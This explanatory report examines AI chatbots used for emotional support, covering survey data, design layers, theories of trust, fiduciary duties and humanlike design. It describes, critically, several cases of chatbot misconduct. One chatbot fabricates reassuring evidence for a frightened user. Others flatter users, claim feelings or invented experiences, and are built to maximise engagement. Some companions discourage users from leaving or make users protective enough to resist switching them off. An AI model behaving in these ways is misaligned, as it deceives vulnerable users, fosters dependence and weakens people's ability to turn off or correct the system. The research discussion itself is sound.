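# Designing trustworthy AI for emotional support: risks to individuals and society

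## Emotional uses of AI and the design choices behind them

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next words and write their replies by making such predictions. People use chatbots for work, homework and questions they once typed into a search engine, but also to talk about grief, quarrels and loneliness. An *emotional context* is any conversation in which a person seeks comfort, companionship or help with feelings, whatever the product's intended purpose. A student who asks a homework helper whether one failed exam has ruined everything is in an emotional context, but one who asks it to list the symptoms of depression for a biology worksheet is not.

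The reply the first student gets depends heavily on decisions a company made months earlier, and companies decide differently for different kinds of product.

### Three kinds of product

A *general-purpose assistant* is a chatbot for many tasks, such as ChatGPT. A *companion app* is designed to sustain a continuing personal relationship with the user. In Replika, for instance, the user creates a character and may talk with it for years. A *purpose-built mental health tool* delivers a psychological treatment or exercise. Woebot, for example, took users through short exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people learn to notice and test the thoughts that make them feel worse.

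Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) point out in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* that mental health tools usually follow set prompts and exercises, whereas AI assistants will talk about anything and were not originally designed to give emotional support. People began using them for it anyway. In the Reddit discussions the researchers analysed, users valued a listener that is always available, lets them stay anonymous, does not judge them and leaves them owing nothing to a friend. The researchers caution that Reddit posters may not resemble other users.

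Much emotional use of AI happens on assistants such as ChatGPT. Among American adults who use AI for social or personal purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI, a companion app, according to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. The center found these people by surveying users of systems like ChatGPT and Gemini, which skews the results towards assistants, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap.

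People confided in chatbots long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and rephrasing the user's statements as questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk with it alone.

### How many people do this

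In a February 2026 survey, about 10% of American adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who use them to search for information (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). About one in five adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

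Three months later the Imagining the Digital Future Center classed 27% of adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". This differs from Pew's figures mostly because the center used a broader definition. It counted anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing or entertaining themselves, which 66% of the group had done. Only 32% of the group had discussed their feelings with AI and 20% had turned to it when lonely. Those shares are about 9% and 5% of internet users, very close to Pew's figures. Wording matters even within one questionnaire. Half of the same group agreed that they use AI to "talk through personal problems or feelings", which is about 14% of internet users.

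Surveys of young people vary more in whom they cover. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* draws on an autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 American teenagers. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) includes people up to 21, and Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) includes children as young as nine. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 students. Outside the United States, the largest recent source is a Gallup survey of over 16,000 people in 16 countries, which Gault (2026) reported on in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

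| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Jed Foundation | US middle and high school students | Companionship | Over 10% |
| Pew Research Center | US, ages 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| RAND | US, ages 12–21 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| Gallup, in Gault | 16 countries, ages 15–22 | As a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media | US AI users, ages 9–17 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems | 37% |
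| The Jed Foundation | US middle and high school students | Any use when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |
| Gallup, in Gault | 16 countries, ages 15–22 | Advice of any kind | 68% |

The Jed Foundation's two rows come from the same students, but the figures differ more than fivefold depending on the question asked. The students attend schools enrolled in the foundation's programmes, so neither figure represents students nationally. When the foundation released fuller results in October, NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that nearly two thirds of the students use chatbots for schoolwork and also either as companions or in moments of distress.

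The 37% in Common Sense Media's survey falls to 13% when only those who discuss their feelings with AI at least weekly are counted, and only 5% of all the children would take a personal problem to a chatbot before a person. An often quoted figure from 2025, that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion, includes those who had tried one only once. About one in three teenagers had used one for social interaction or relationships, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*.

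Between one in eight and one in five American teenagers probably go to a chatbot for emotional help, and perhaps a third have talked to one about their feelings at some point. The number is rising. RAND ran similar surveys a year apart and found 13.1%, then 19.2%, an increase that a change of definition cannot easily explain.

### One message through six layers

Companies make design choices at six layers: training, persona and instructions, memory, interface, safety systems and business model. Suppose someone types "nobody would miss me if I left" late at night. The person may mean leaving a job, a town or a marriage, or ending their life, and the words alone do not make clear which.

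Training sets a model's default reply. After a model has learned from general text, developers usually add preference training, which pushes it towards replies that people, or models standing in for them, rate higher. When a user asks whether anyone would miss them if they left, a model whose raters liked warm reassurance will tend to answer that of course people would. A model trained on examples that clinicians wrote and rated is more likely to ask what the user means by "left".

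The company then gives the model a persona through written instructions placed before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. The same model can answer as a neutral assistant that suggests calling a friend, as a girlfriend character who protests that *she* would miss the user, or as a coach that proposes writing down the evidence for and against the thought. Users write instructions too. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 28% of companion users had told their chatbot how to treat them and 16% had customised its personality. An instruction such as "never send me to a therapist" may still affect the chatbot's answers a month later.

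A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless the company stores earlier material and feeds it back in. A bleak message looks like gloom about work if a stored note says the user wants to quit a job, but like an emergency if the note mentions a suicide attempt in the spring. If the company kept only the note about the job, the model's reply could be worse than if it had no memory at all.

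Voice is the interface choice most obviously relevant to this message. A flat tone or a long pause could help show what the speaker means, but those cues are lost if engineers convert speech to text before the model receives it. Notifications matter after the user closes the app. The next morning, the app could send one asking how the night went, or one complaining that it had been left alone. A reminder to take a break may help someone who has been typing for four hours, but it may feel like being shut out if it appears straight after this message.

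Many products also have safety systems separate from the main model, such as a classifier that scores messages for signs of danger. A simple keyword filter would miss a message that hints at suicide without mentioning death. A more sensitive classifier is more likely to catch it, but would also show a crisis line to some people who are in no danger. The company chooses how sensitive the classifier is and whether a flagged message leads to a helpline number, a more cautious model or a human reviewer. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had said where to find mental health support. The figure was 48% among those who were at least sometimes lonely. These figures don't show how often chatbots failed to refer children who needed help, because many of the conversations will have needed no referral.

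The business model affects the message only indirectly, through what the company measures when it adjusts the other five layers. A company that sells subscriptions or advertising gains when users stay longer and come back, while one that sells to a health service has to show that patients' symptoms improved. Users have some sense of this incentive. Of the companion users surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 27% said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking.

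### From design to harm

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for tracing how design choices like these can lead to harm. It defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designers intended, so an assistant counts once somebody has bonded with it. The framework is a diagram that links causes to traits of the system, and those traits to harms.

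Some of the eight causes are design choices. Developers may optimise for engagement, as those of the companion chatbot XiaoIce did, or train on text that often depicts jealous lovers. They may aim for believability, so that users suspend their disbelief about the system's feelings. They may also put what users want now ahead of what they would want on reflection, which Knox and colleagues compare to handing a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit. The other causes are background conditions: commercial incentives, short product cycles, the lack of settled norms for relationships with AI, and the fact that software does not age.

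The researchers first identified eighteen traits that might do harm, then traced each back to possible causes and forward to possible harms. They analyse four traits in detail. One is the absence of natural endpoints. A software companion never moves away or dies, and a company that depends on subscriptions has little reason to build in an ending, so the user has to end the relationship. Replika users have described feeling guilty at the thought of deleting or neglecting their companion. Another trait is the companion's vulnerability to being discontinued by its maker.

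The harms affect users, their relationships and society. Guilt of that kind harms the user. High attachment anxiety, the third trait discussed in detail, mostly damages the user's relationships. For example, a character that sounds hurt whenever its user goes out with friends may lead the user to go out less. The harms from the fourth trait, a tendency to make people protective, extend to society. Knox and colleagues worry that people who feel for a system might refuse to switch it off even when they believe it is dangerous. They also list reduced human social influence, meaning that a smaller share of the influence on people comes from other people.

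A companion that answers the late-night message with "I would miss you, please don't leave me" shows two of these traits. That reply might help one person through the night but lead another to stay for the companion's sake.

Knox and colleagues consider a system harmful to a person if the person fares worse overall with it than they would have without it, or if they fare worse than they would have with a more responsibly designed version.

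The second comparison means that a company cannot clear its product merely by showing that users are better off with it than with nothing. An isolated man might feel better with a jealous AI companion than with none, even though it talks him out of visiting his sister. He would still be worse off than with a version that didn't discourage the visit. This standard is perhaps too demanding, since almost any product could be better. Knox and colleagues limit it by refusing to count a failure to benefit as a harm, but the distinction is hard to maintain because any shortfall against a better version can be described as either. The most workable reading counts what the system does to the man, such as discouraging the visit, but not the helpful features it lacks.

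Knox and colleagues state that every arrow in the diagram is a hypothesis. Their group, which spans computer science, psychology, communication, law and literature, included a trait if they found it plausibly harmful, and drew on science fiction as well as real incidents. The Replika posts show that some users feel guilty about leaving, but not how common this guilt is. They also don't show whether a companion with a built-in ending would prevent it, which a randomised trial could test.

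The main benefit claimed for these systems is that they can support people who would otherwise have nobody to talk to. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that AI can offer support people would otherwise go without where stigma is strong or care is scarce, and they cite an experiment in which AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as another human did. People in need are also more likely to turn to AI. In Common Sense Media's survey, 14% of children who often feel lonely would take a personal problem to a chatbot first, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever feel lonely. These figures don't establish whether AI helps them. Gallup also found more loneliness among young people with AI companions but, as Gault reports, could not tell whether the loneliness came first.

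Users without a close friend are probably a minority, at least among the young. Around 93% of Gallup's respondents had a strong in-person friendship and 33% used AI as a companion, so at least three quarters of the companion users had such a friend. But people with close friends may still be unable to tell them everything. Becker's Behavioral Health's *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI* reports that 63% of the young Americans who seek such advice from chatbots had told nobody that they do so. Among the companion users surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 39% had told AI things that they would not tell other people.

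## Trust and trustworthiness

A user who tells a chatbot something that nobody else knows risks getting bad advice, having the company keep the conversation, and forming a habit that is hard to stop. *Trust* is a user's willingness to rely on a system even though its failure could harm them. *Trustworthiness* is the set of properties of the system and its provider that justify this reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry stresses that trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property, so either can exist without the other.

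The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Trust therefore requires more than being able to predict what someone will do. For example, staff may keep bad news to themselves because they are certain that their boss punishes whoever brings it.

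*Mere reliance* means counting on something to happen without counting on anyone's goodwill or commitment. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gave the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, whereas a friend who repeats a secret betrays the person who told it. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what.

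*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches what a system can do. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. In one of their examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. People can also trust a system for one function and not another. Someone might be right to trust a chatbot to help word an apology to a sister, but wrong to trust its opinion on whether she will accept it.

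### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of reasons for trusting someone to three. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting person, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. They had coworkers and managers in mind, so the three reasons need some adapting before they apply to a chatbot.

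Ability in emotional support requires a system not only to express sympathy fluently but also to recognize when a message that sounds like ordinary gloom signals danger, and to ask a question when it lacks the facts to advise. Ability is specific to a domain, so a model's skill at mathematics or coding is weak evidence of how it will handle a frightened teenager.

Benevolence is the hardest part of trustworthiness to apply to AI. Mayer and colleagues' main example is a mentor who helps a younger colleague without being required to or rewarded for it. A language model probably does not want anything for its users, so the practical test is how the system behaves when the user's good conflicts with the company's revenue. Warm language alone is not enough to pass this test, but a companion app would pass if it encouraged a lonely user to accept a dinner invitation, even though it would lose an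 evening's conversation.

Integrity requires the chatbot to tell the truth and its provider to keep the promises the chatbot makes. Only the company can keep a promise like "I'll always be here for you," and it may retire the model next month. Integrity also requires principles that users find acceptable. A firm that openly puts profit first in every decision is consistent, but users can't credit it with integrity unless they accept that principle.

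Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship and benevolence to matter more as evidence of it builds up. With a chatbot, much of the apparent evidence is kind language, which takes no effort to produce and which preference training tends to reward. Months of conversation can therefore make a user more confident of the system's benevolence without providing evidence of it.

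### Why calibration is hard

The crew of the *Royal Majesty* eventually found out that they had trusted the wrong instrument. People who seek comfort from a chatbot get feedback much sooner, but mostly about whether they feel better. Relief can come within minutes, while any harm builds up over months. It may include fewer calls to friends, untreated depression or a quarrel made worse by one-sided advice. These problems have other possible causes, and users never see how they would have fared without the chatbot.

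Researchers often rely on users' short-term ratings of emotional support. In *From Dyads to Groups*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments comparing support from several AI agents with support from one. People rated the group's support as more helpful, apparently because they felt more connected to the group. But these ratings were users' own judgements of how much the support helped them cope, and overtrust would raise them too.

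Comfort and harm can also occur together. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's relationships with AI companions, recorded emotional dependence alongside harm to relationships 25 times, and trust in the companion's judgement alongside such harm 21 times. One participant told a companion that talking had been comforting and a relief. The counts suggest that a user's relief is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, though they don't show that trust caused the harm.

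Developers can try to improve calibration directly. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of chatbots for community health workers, proposes that the chatbot show when it is unsure and direct the worker to a supervisor or a manual. It also warns that humanlike cues can increase reliance even when the system is wrong, and *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) also concludes that such cues foster misplaced trust. A health worker can check a dose in a manual, but someone seeking emotional support has no manual for questions such as whether to forgive their father.

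Another option is to design chatbots that give users less to overtrust. *Trust by Design* (2026) describes CASELy, a chatbot for social and emotional learning that asks questions and gives no advice. In interviews after a pilot, participants described experiences that fit the theory of calibration, and the paper presents this as validation. But interviews can only show how people felt about the chatbot. To show that their trust was calibrated, the study would have to compare it with how well the chatbot performed.

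### How regular users come to trust a chatbot

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who already used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, participants filled in a diary form after each such conversation and could upload the conversation itself, which produced 92 diary entries and 75 transcripts. The researchers then interviewed each participant for 25 to 75 minutes. Most participants were young, lived in cities and were based in the UK, and none was taking mental health medication.

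Trust usually grew in stages. Some participants were sceptical at first, and nine began using the chatbot for other things before gradually turning to personal topics. Eleven gained confidence by checking what it told them, for instance against what a doctor had said. Seventeen learned to shape its replies through prompts and feedback, and 21 felt in control of the conversation. For eleven, chatting became a habit or brought a feeling of closeness. One of them, whom the researchers call Leigh, described picking up the phone almost automatically for "an emotional dump" after six months.

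Checking a chatbot's claims against a doctor's advice improves the calibration of trust, but shaping its replies may not. One participant, Miran, said that "the specificity of my instructions makes me trust the AI a bit more". Good instructions can make a chatbot more useful, but someone who adjusts it until the answers feel right may also be filtering out answers they needed to hear. Volpato and colleagues raise a related worry that customisation produces familiarity that feels like trust but gives no sound basis for it.

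In the transcripts, the chatbots' messages averaged 266 words and the participants' averaged 38. The chatbots complimented or encouraged 16 of the participants, reminded 12 that they were always available, and gave confident, assertive advice to 11. Thirteen participants worried about misleading or inappropriate replies, and twelve about flattery, addiction or isolation. Even so, 22 of the 24 reported that their mood had improved during or after conversations.

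Because the study recruited only current, frequent users, it left out people who had tried a chatbot, felt let down and stopped. It describes how trust develops among people who kept using chatbots.

### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

Some philosophers would say that these participants were only relying on their chatbots, even if they believed they were trusting them. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues this against a European Commission expert group that had called for "trustworthy AI". The argument builds on Baier's account and is roughly as follows.

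1. Trust differs from mere reliance because those who trust can suffer betrayal, while those who merely rely can only suffer disappointment.
2. Betrayal is possible only if one party was counting on the other's goodwill, or on the other's commitment to do what the relationship requires.
3. Goodwill requires an ability to care, and to be moved by the fact that someone is counting on you. Commitment requires an ability to bear responsibility for what you do.
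4. AI systems have neither ability.
5. AI systems can therefore be reliable, but not trustworthy.

Ryan grants that an AI system can be competent, and that people can have confidence in it and be vulnerable to it. That would be enough for trust on what Ryan calls the rational account, which treats trust as a prediction about behaviour. Ryan rejects this account with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but few people would call him trustworthy. Ryan also has the practical concern that calling a machine trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and deploy it.

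Ryan wrote about systems built for narrow tasks, and today's assistants are far more general. Their generality alone does not undermine the fourth premise, which is about feeling and responsibility, because a system could answer every question well without having either.

The second premise is easier to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics object that we trust strangers without assuming they have goodwill towards us, and that a con artist depends on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. *Beyond the algorithm* summarises an alternative account by the philosophers Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion, in which a trustworthy person or thing is strongly disposed to meet its obligations. Goodwill strengthens trustworthiness but isn't required for it. An AI system's obligations come from its functions, meaning what its designers intended it to do and what it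 has a history of doing successfully. This account fits ordinary speech better. *Trustworthy AI*, a set of replies to commentators, points out that people say they trust their own well-kept car and distrust a neighbour's old one, and that any theory that says they are all mistaken has to explain why.

In emotional contexts, however, functions are an unreliable source of obligations. If a companion app was designed to keep people talking and has done so for years, it fulfils its function each time it persuades a user to stay up and chat instead of going to bed. The account needs obligations from outside the product, such as from law or professional ethics.

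### Trusting the provider

One reply to the goodwill argument is that the proper object of trust is the company rather than the software, and Ryan accepts this. In one of Ryan's examples, eBay's users rely on the website to work but trust the company, or the people in it, to protect them from fraud. Similarly, someone who tells a companion app about a drinking problem relies on the software to respond and trusts the company with the information. If the company uses that information to target advertisements for alcohol, the user has good reason to feel betrayed and can blame the company.

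Companies that offer chatbots for emotional support have mixed motives. Baier describes a shopkeeper whose customers rely on his concern for profit to keep him from selling poisoned food. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as that doesn't interfere with profit. A business that earns more when conversations run longer may face a conflict between profit and users' welfare every day. Users don't necessarily trust the provider, either. April, a participant in *Generative Confidants*, doubted that the company had "pure intentions" in storing personal data but still used the chatbot for support.

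A second reply is that legal duties of loyalty can take the place of goodwill. Potter's employer is a counterexample, since the law made him reliable without making him trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues also cite research that describes legal remedies as weak, impersonal substitutes for trust. Both points matter less to someone confiding in a commercial product than they would in a friendship, because that person mainly needs the company not to exploit what it learns. A company that holds back only out of fear meets that need for as long as regulators and courts enforce the duty. The law also provides a party that must answer for the harm, which Ryan argues is missing in machines.

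### Chatbots as fiduciaries

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes holding conversational agents to the standard of a fiduciary. Fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and investment advisers, could take advantage of the people they serve, so the law requires them to act in those people's best interests. Loyalty in this narrow sense means not benefiting themselves at a client's expense without the client's consent, and doesn't require affection.

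Erickson argues that a company takes on an adviser's responsibilities when it designs its product to seem understanding, attentive and competent to advise, and that three duties follow from this.

- **Best interest.** The agent must act in good faith, though it may make honest mistakes. It would not prolong conversations at the cost of a user's mental health, and it would change its behaviour when a user showed signs of distress.
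- **Conflicts of interest.** The provider must disclose conflicts or remove them, or the agent must decline to answer. A platform that takes money from payday lenders would have to say so when a user asks about business loans.
- **Privacy.** The provider may not sell or exploit what users disclose in ways that harm them. It would need explicit permission to share it, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation.

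Disclosing a conflict of interest works better for someone taking out a loan than for someone who is grieving. A subscription companion app could accurately put a notice above almost every message saying that the company gains when the user keeps talking, but people would soon stop reading it. Removing the conflict by no longer rewarding longer conversations would be more effective. Erickson admits that such changes could reduce engagement in the short run but expects them to build trust over time.

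One of the three objections Erickson considers is that a chatbot is a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. Erickson answers that a hammer does not advise people on every part of their lives, and that the duty can in any case fall on the companies. The second answer is enough by itself and is compatible with Ryan's argument.

Critics may also call the duty unworkable. Erickson replies that law firms and medical practices could have said the same, yet they manage. This reply addresses the objection about cost better than the question of how a company would carry out the duty. A lawyer knows the client and can explain a decision to a court, whereas a chatbot company has to turn "best interest" into training data and rules for millions of strangers. Erickson accepts that the phrase's meaning varies between cultures, and offers no test for whether a company has applied it correctly.

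The last objection is that a fiduciary chatbot might interfere with users' autonomy, for example by refusing to recommend a vape because vaping is unhealthy. Erickson wants the chatbot to inform and warn like a good adviser, and to refuse only in egregious cases. Where to draw the line might depend on how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it falls on other people. Many of the harms feared from emotional use are gradual and fall mainly on the user, which would favor going along with the request. The duty may therefore give users the least protection against gradual harms, which are the hardest for them to notice.

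### Two test cases

Owen, a participant in *Generative Confidants*, had cut off contact with an abusive relative and was afraid that the relative, who knew Owen's address, would turn up. The chatbot had no record of similar cases, but it replied that it had seen many people in this situation, "none of which have been found or harassed by their abusers".

The reply sounded kind, and a friend might have said something similar out of real goodwill. It still failed on ability, because the chatbot could not assess the danger, and on integrity, because the chatbot invented its evidence. Owen would have had no good reason to rely on the reply, even if the relative never came. Someone who believed it might decide not to change the locks. On Ryan's view, the chatbot could not betray Owen, but the company that released it could. The reply would also be hard to excuse under Erickson's standard, because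 making up experience is not an honest mistake about risk.

In the interview, Owen said that an AI might just be comforting people because its maker would otherwise lose customers. This general awareness may not have helped Owen, because a frightened person cannot use it to work out which of the reassuring sentences is false.

The other case is a user who knows exactly what the chatbot is. A participant called Syrl told the researchers that it did not understand them on a semantic or emotional level and that they were skeptical of its answers, yet described it as perhaps a best friend. On Baier's account, Syrl cannot properly trust the chatbot as a friend, because it has no goodwill to rely on. Confiding in it need not be a mistake, though. Some people feel better just from typing out what is on their mind, and this benefit does not depend on goodwill, since a diary can provide it too.

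Baier notes that when we confide in a friend, we trust them both to listen and to keep the matter private. A chatbot can listen in a limited sense, but privacy depends on the company that runs it. A user may know that the listener is a machine and still misjudge who will read the conversation, or how a year of confiding in a chatbot will affect their friendships.

That clarity may also be hard to maintain. Leigh, who spoke of suspending disbelief to talk to the chatbot as a friend, received the message "I feel this in my bones". Volpato and colleagues found that chatbots claimed to be present or to have feelings in eight participants' transcripts, and suggest that the chatbots' personal, positive and persuasive language discourages people from remembering that they are talking to a machine.

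## Humanlike design

The chatbot that wrote "I feel this in my bones" to Leigh has no body, and its developers could have trained it not to write such sentences. *Anthropomorphic design* means the humanlike cues that a company puts into a system, such as a name, a voice or claims to have feelings. *Anthropomorphism* means attributing human qualities to the system, which users do with very little encouragement. In an experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched triangles and a circle move around a screen described pursuit, fear and escape.

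Deception requires causing someone else to hold a false belief, and on most accounts doing so deliberately. A companion app with a human name and face doesn't deceive users who understand that it is an AI, but the same name and face in a helpline's chat window could convince people that a volunteer is typing.

### The cues

Experiments on names and wording have given mixed results, according to a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. In one experiment, people found a chatbot more human when it had a human name, informal language and a conversational manner, but the researcher changed all three at once, so the effect of each is unclear. Another team replaced "the system" with "I" and found no overall increase in anthropomorphism. A third team found that expressions of shared feeling made a chatbot seem more human if it was openly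 a chatbot, but not if it had a human name.

Voice adds tone and hesitation to an AI's words. When OpenAI first tested the voice mode of its model GPT-4o, researchers noticed users telling it things like "This is our last day together."

When chatbots claim to have feelings, they often invent personal experiences too. In an example from *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), a user says that parties make them anxious and asks how the chatbot copes. It replies, "For me, I've found it helpful to take some deep breaths", and describes stepping outside when things get too much. The advice is sensible, but the chatbot presents it as coming from experiences it has never had.

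A typing delay is a pause that software adds before showing a reply, often with moving dots. It suggests that someone is choosing their words. Only the added time is a humanlike cue, because some waiting is real computing time.

Memory of earlier conversations is harder to classify. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) lists displays of memory among the things that lead people to see chatbots as human, and a user may feel known when a chatbot asks about last week's job interview. But memory also spares a grieving person from explaining again who died. A company can delete a chatbot's invented childhood without taking anything useful from the user, but deleting its memory would remove this benefit.

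### Why fluent language is enough

Even if a company removed all of these cues, many users would still sense a mind behind the text. René Descartes thought that using words appropriately in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Until a few years ago this rule worked well in practice, because only people could do it. Language models, which are trained on people's writing, can now do it too, whether or not any thought is involved.

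Coherent, responsive sentences create an impression of someone who understands, and that impression can be much stronger than the evidence for it. Freire and colleagues call this *linguistic pareidolia*, after the tendency to see faces in clouds. The term leaves open whether a machine could ever have a mind.

Knowing how the system works may do little to stop people from seeing it as humanlike or feeling close to it. The review describes a study in which school students spent a week learning to program Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Afterwards they thought it was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they did not find it significantly less human.

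### Twenty-one concerns

The same review sorts 21 concerns about anthropomorphism into five categories: epistemic, affective, human agency, normative, and societal and institutional. It is a narrative review, so the number of concerns in a category doesn't indicate how common or serious they are. Several of the concerns have little to do with using AI for emotional support, such as the worry that scientists will all come to rely on similar systems.

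The main epistemic concern is that users will trust a chatbot too much. In one study, people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were slightly less likely to. The study was correlational, but it suggests that a chatbot giving bad advice is more persuasive when it sounds confident than when it claims to be sad.

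A chatbot's claims to have feelings matter more for the emotional concerns, which include over-attachment, misplaced empathy and manipulation. Some Replika users put what they saw as the chatbot's needs ahead of their own. Losing a companion chatbot also seems to hurt more when it seemed more human. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found more intense grief in posts by users who strongly humanised theirs.

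In their discussion of human agency, Freire and colleagues describe the philosopher Marchegiani's argument that people who wrongly believe a chatbot has human qualities apply the rules of human relationships to it, so their actions stop matching their intentions. For example, someone might stay up late to keep a companion chatbot company out of kindness. If no one is there to receive that kindness, they have lost sleep without doing what they intended.

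One normative concern is the guilt people feel about deleting a chatbot, which Knox and colleagues described. Another is Ryan's worry that blame will shift from companies to machines. Whether the guilt is misplaced depends on whether the system has feelings, and the review finds no independent evidence that existing systems do. It discusses the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's proposal that AI systems should prompt only the emotions that suit their real capacities and moral standing. A companion that begs its user not to leave would not meet that standard unless it could suffer.

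One societal concern is *humanwashing*, in which a company uses a friendly persona to make its product look more capable or harmless than it is.

### How often assistants act human

Ibrahim and colleagues built a test called AnthroBench to measure how often models produce humanlike behaviour. It covers 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building such as empathy and validation.

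The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as what the model liked to do as a child, and adapted each to eight scenarios, which gave 960 conversations per model. A *simulated user*, here a language model playing an ordinary person, kept each conversation going for five turns. Three *judge models*, language models that score another model's replies against written criteria, checked every reply for 13 of the behaviours. A behaviour counted when at least two of the three judges found it. The researchers measured the remaining behaviour, saying "I", by counting pronouns.

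The four models came from different companies but behaved much alike. Relationship-building was the most common type of behaviour in all of them, and only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in over half of every model's messages. Humanlike behaviour was most frequent when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that developers train models to avoid mentioning a family or childhood, but also to be friendly.

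For nine of the 14 humanlike behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. Once a model had behaved in a humanlike way, it was also more likely to do so in its next message. A company that tests only single replies would miss much of this behaviour.

To check that the behaviours affect real people, the researchers had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of the same model, one instructed to behave in humanlike ways often and the other rarely. People rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the difference is good evidence that developers can change how human a model seems. But the less humanlike version still scored above the middle of the scale, as one would expect if fluent language accounts for much of the impression.

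The four models date from 2024 and companies have since replaced them, so the profiles may be outdated. Many of the opening questions invited humanlike answers, so the frequencies are probably higher than in ordinary use. Five turns are also very few compared with months of talking to a companion.

### Three weeks with a companion

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both tasks involve typing alone on a device, so the comparison partly isolates the effect of having a companion to talk to. The 155 people who finished did their task on more than six days a week on average.

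The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (how satisfied people are with their social lives) or in how they thought the task had affected their relationships. The trial had so few participants that it could have missed small effects. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14 (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

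Within the chatbot group, people who had a stronger wish to connect at the start anthropomorphised Replika more (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people did not (0.03). Those who anthropomorphised it more reported larger effects on their relationships (0.52), and these effects tended to be good. Guingrich and Graziano estimate that anthropomorphism accounts for about 57% of the link between wanting to connect and reporting an effect. They consider it a key way that chatbots influence human relationships, and a possible cause for concern.

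The trial gives only weak support for that mechanism. Guingrich and Graziano randomised who got a chatbot, but not how human it seemed, so people who enjoyed Replika may have rated it as both more human and more helpful. Those who anthropomorphised it more did not score differently on the social health scale. The same correlation also appeared, though weaker (0.33), among the word-game players, some of whom attributed a mind to the games, so part of the pattern may come from how people fill in questionnaires.

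The trial also tested for greater effects on vulnerable people. The 31 chatbot users with worse mental health, more loneliness and lower self-esteem reported no larger effects on their relationships than the other 47.

Four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey (22%) had kept using Replika, while 40 of the 65 word-game players (62%) had kept playing. This is evidence against the idea that most people who try a humanlike companion find it hard to give up. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion, since these participants were paid to use one and most soon lost interest. A few people may still find a companion very hard to give up, even if most stop easily.

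### "They know it's a machine"

One defence of humanlike design is that if a company tells users they are talking to a machine, nobody is deceived, so there is no harm.

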